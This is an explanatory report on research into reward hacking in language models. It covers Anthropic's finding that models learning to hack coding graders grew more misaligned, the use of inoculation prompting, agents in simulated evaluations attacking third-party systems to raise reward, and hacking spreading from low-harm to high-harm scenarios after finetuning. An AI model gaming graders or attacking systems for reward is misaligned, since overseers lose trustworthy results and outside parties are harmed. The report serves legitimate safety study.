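In an experiment published in November 2025, Anthropic studied what can happen when a model learns to hack its reward. Its researchers first fine-tuned a model on synthetic documents about reward hacking, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production environments. They counted hacking as having begun when successful hacks exceeded 2% of episodes in a training step. As the model learned to hack, it became more misaligned on all six of their evaluations, which tested for other kinds of bad behaviour. They also trained a model on the same tasks while discouraging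 hacks, which helps separate the effect of hacking from that of reinforcement learning in general. Because the documents had introduced the model to reward hacking, the experiment does not measure how often hacking begins in ordinary training.

IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that blatant misalignment almost disappeared when researchers told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. Anthropic calls this inoculation prompting and uses it in training Claude. It plausibly works because a hack that the instructions permit breaks no rule, so rewarding the hack does not also reward breaking rules. Inoculation prompting addresses how the behaviour generalises, but it does not close the proxy gap in training, because the grader is still flawed and the model can still earn reward for tasks it has not completed.

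In August 2026, Phan and three colleagues at Anthropic reported that after they trained a model in environments with deliberate loopholes, the resulting agents attacked third-party systems in simulated evaluations to obtain higher rewards. This extends the earlier result from misbehaviour in general to attacks that serve the reward itself. Because the loopholes were deliberate, the experiment does not estimate how often commercial training produces such an agent.

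Supervised finetuning, like reinforcement learning, can produce this kind of generalisation. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that models' rate of hacking in scenarios where it required serious harm rose from 28% to 78% after they were trained on examples of reward hacking that did little harm. The study cautions that the models may have recognised that they were being tested.

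Other models have been harder to train into reward hacking. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than they expected to produce reward hacking through reinforcement learning. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to generalise hacking from one coding problem to another. When they fine-tuned models on examples instead, the GPT-OSS family generalised hacking much more readily than Qwen 3 did. The same number of loopholes in training may therefore have very different effects on different model families.
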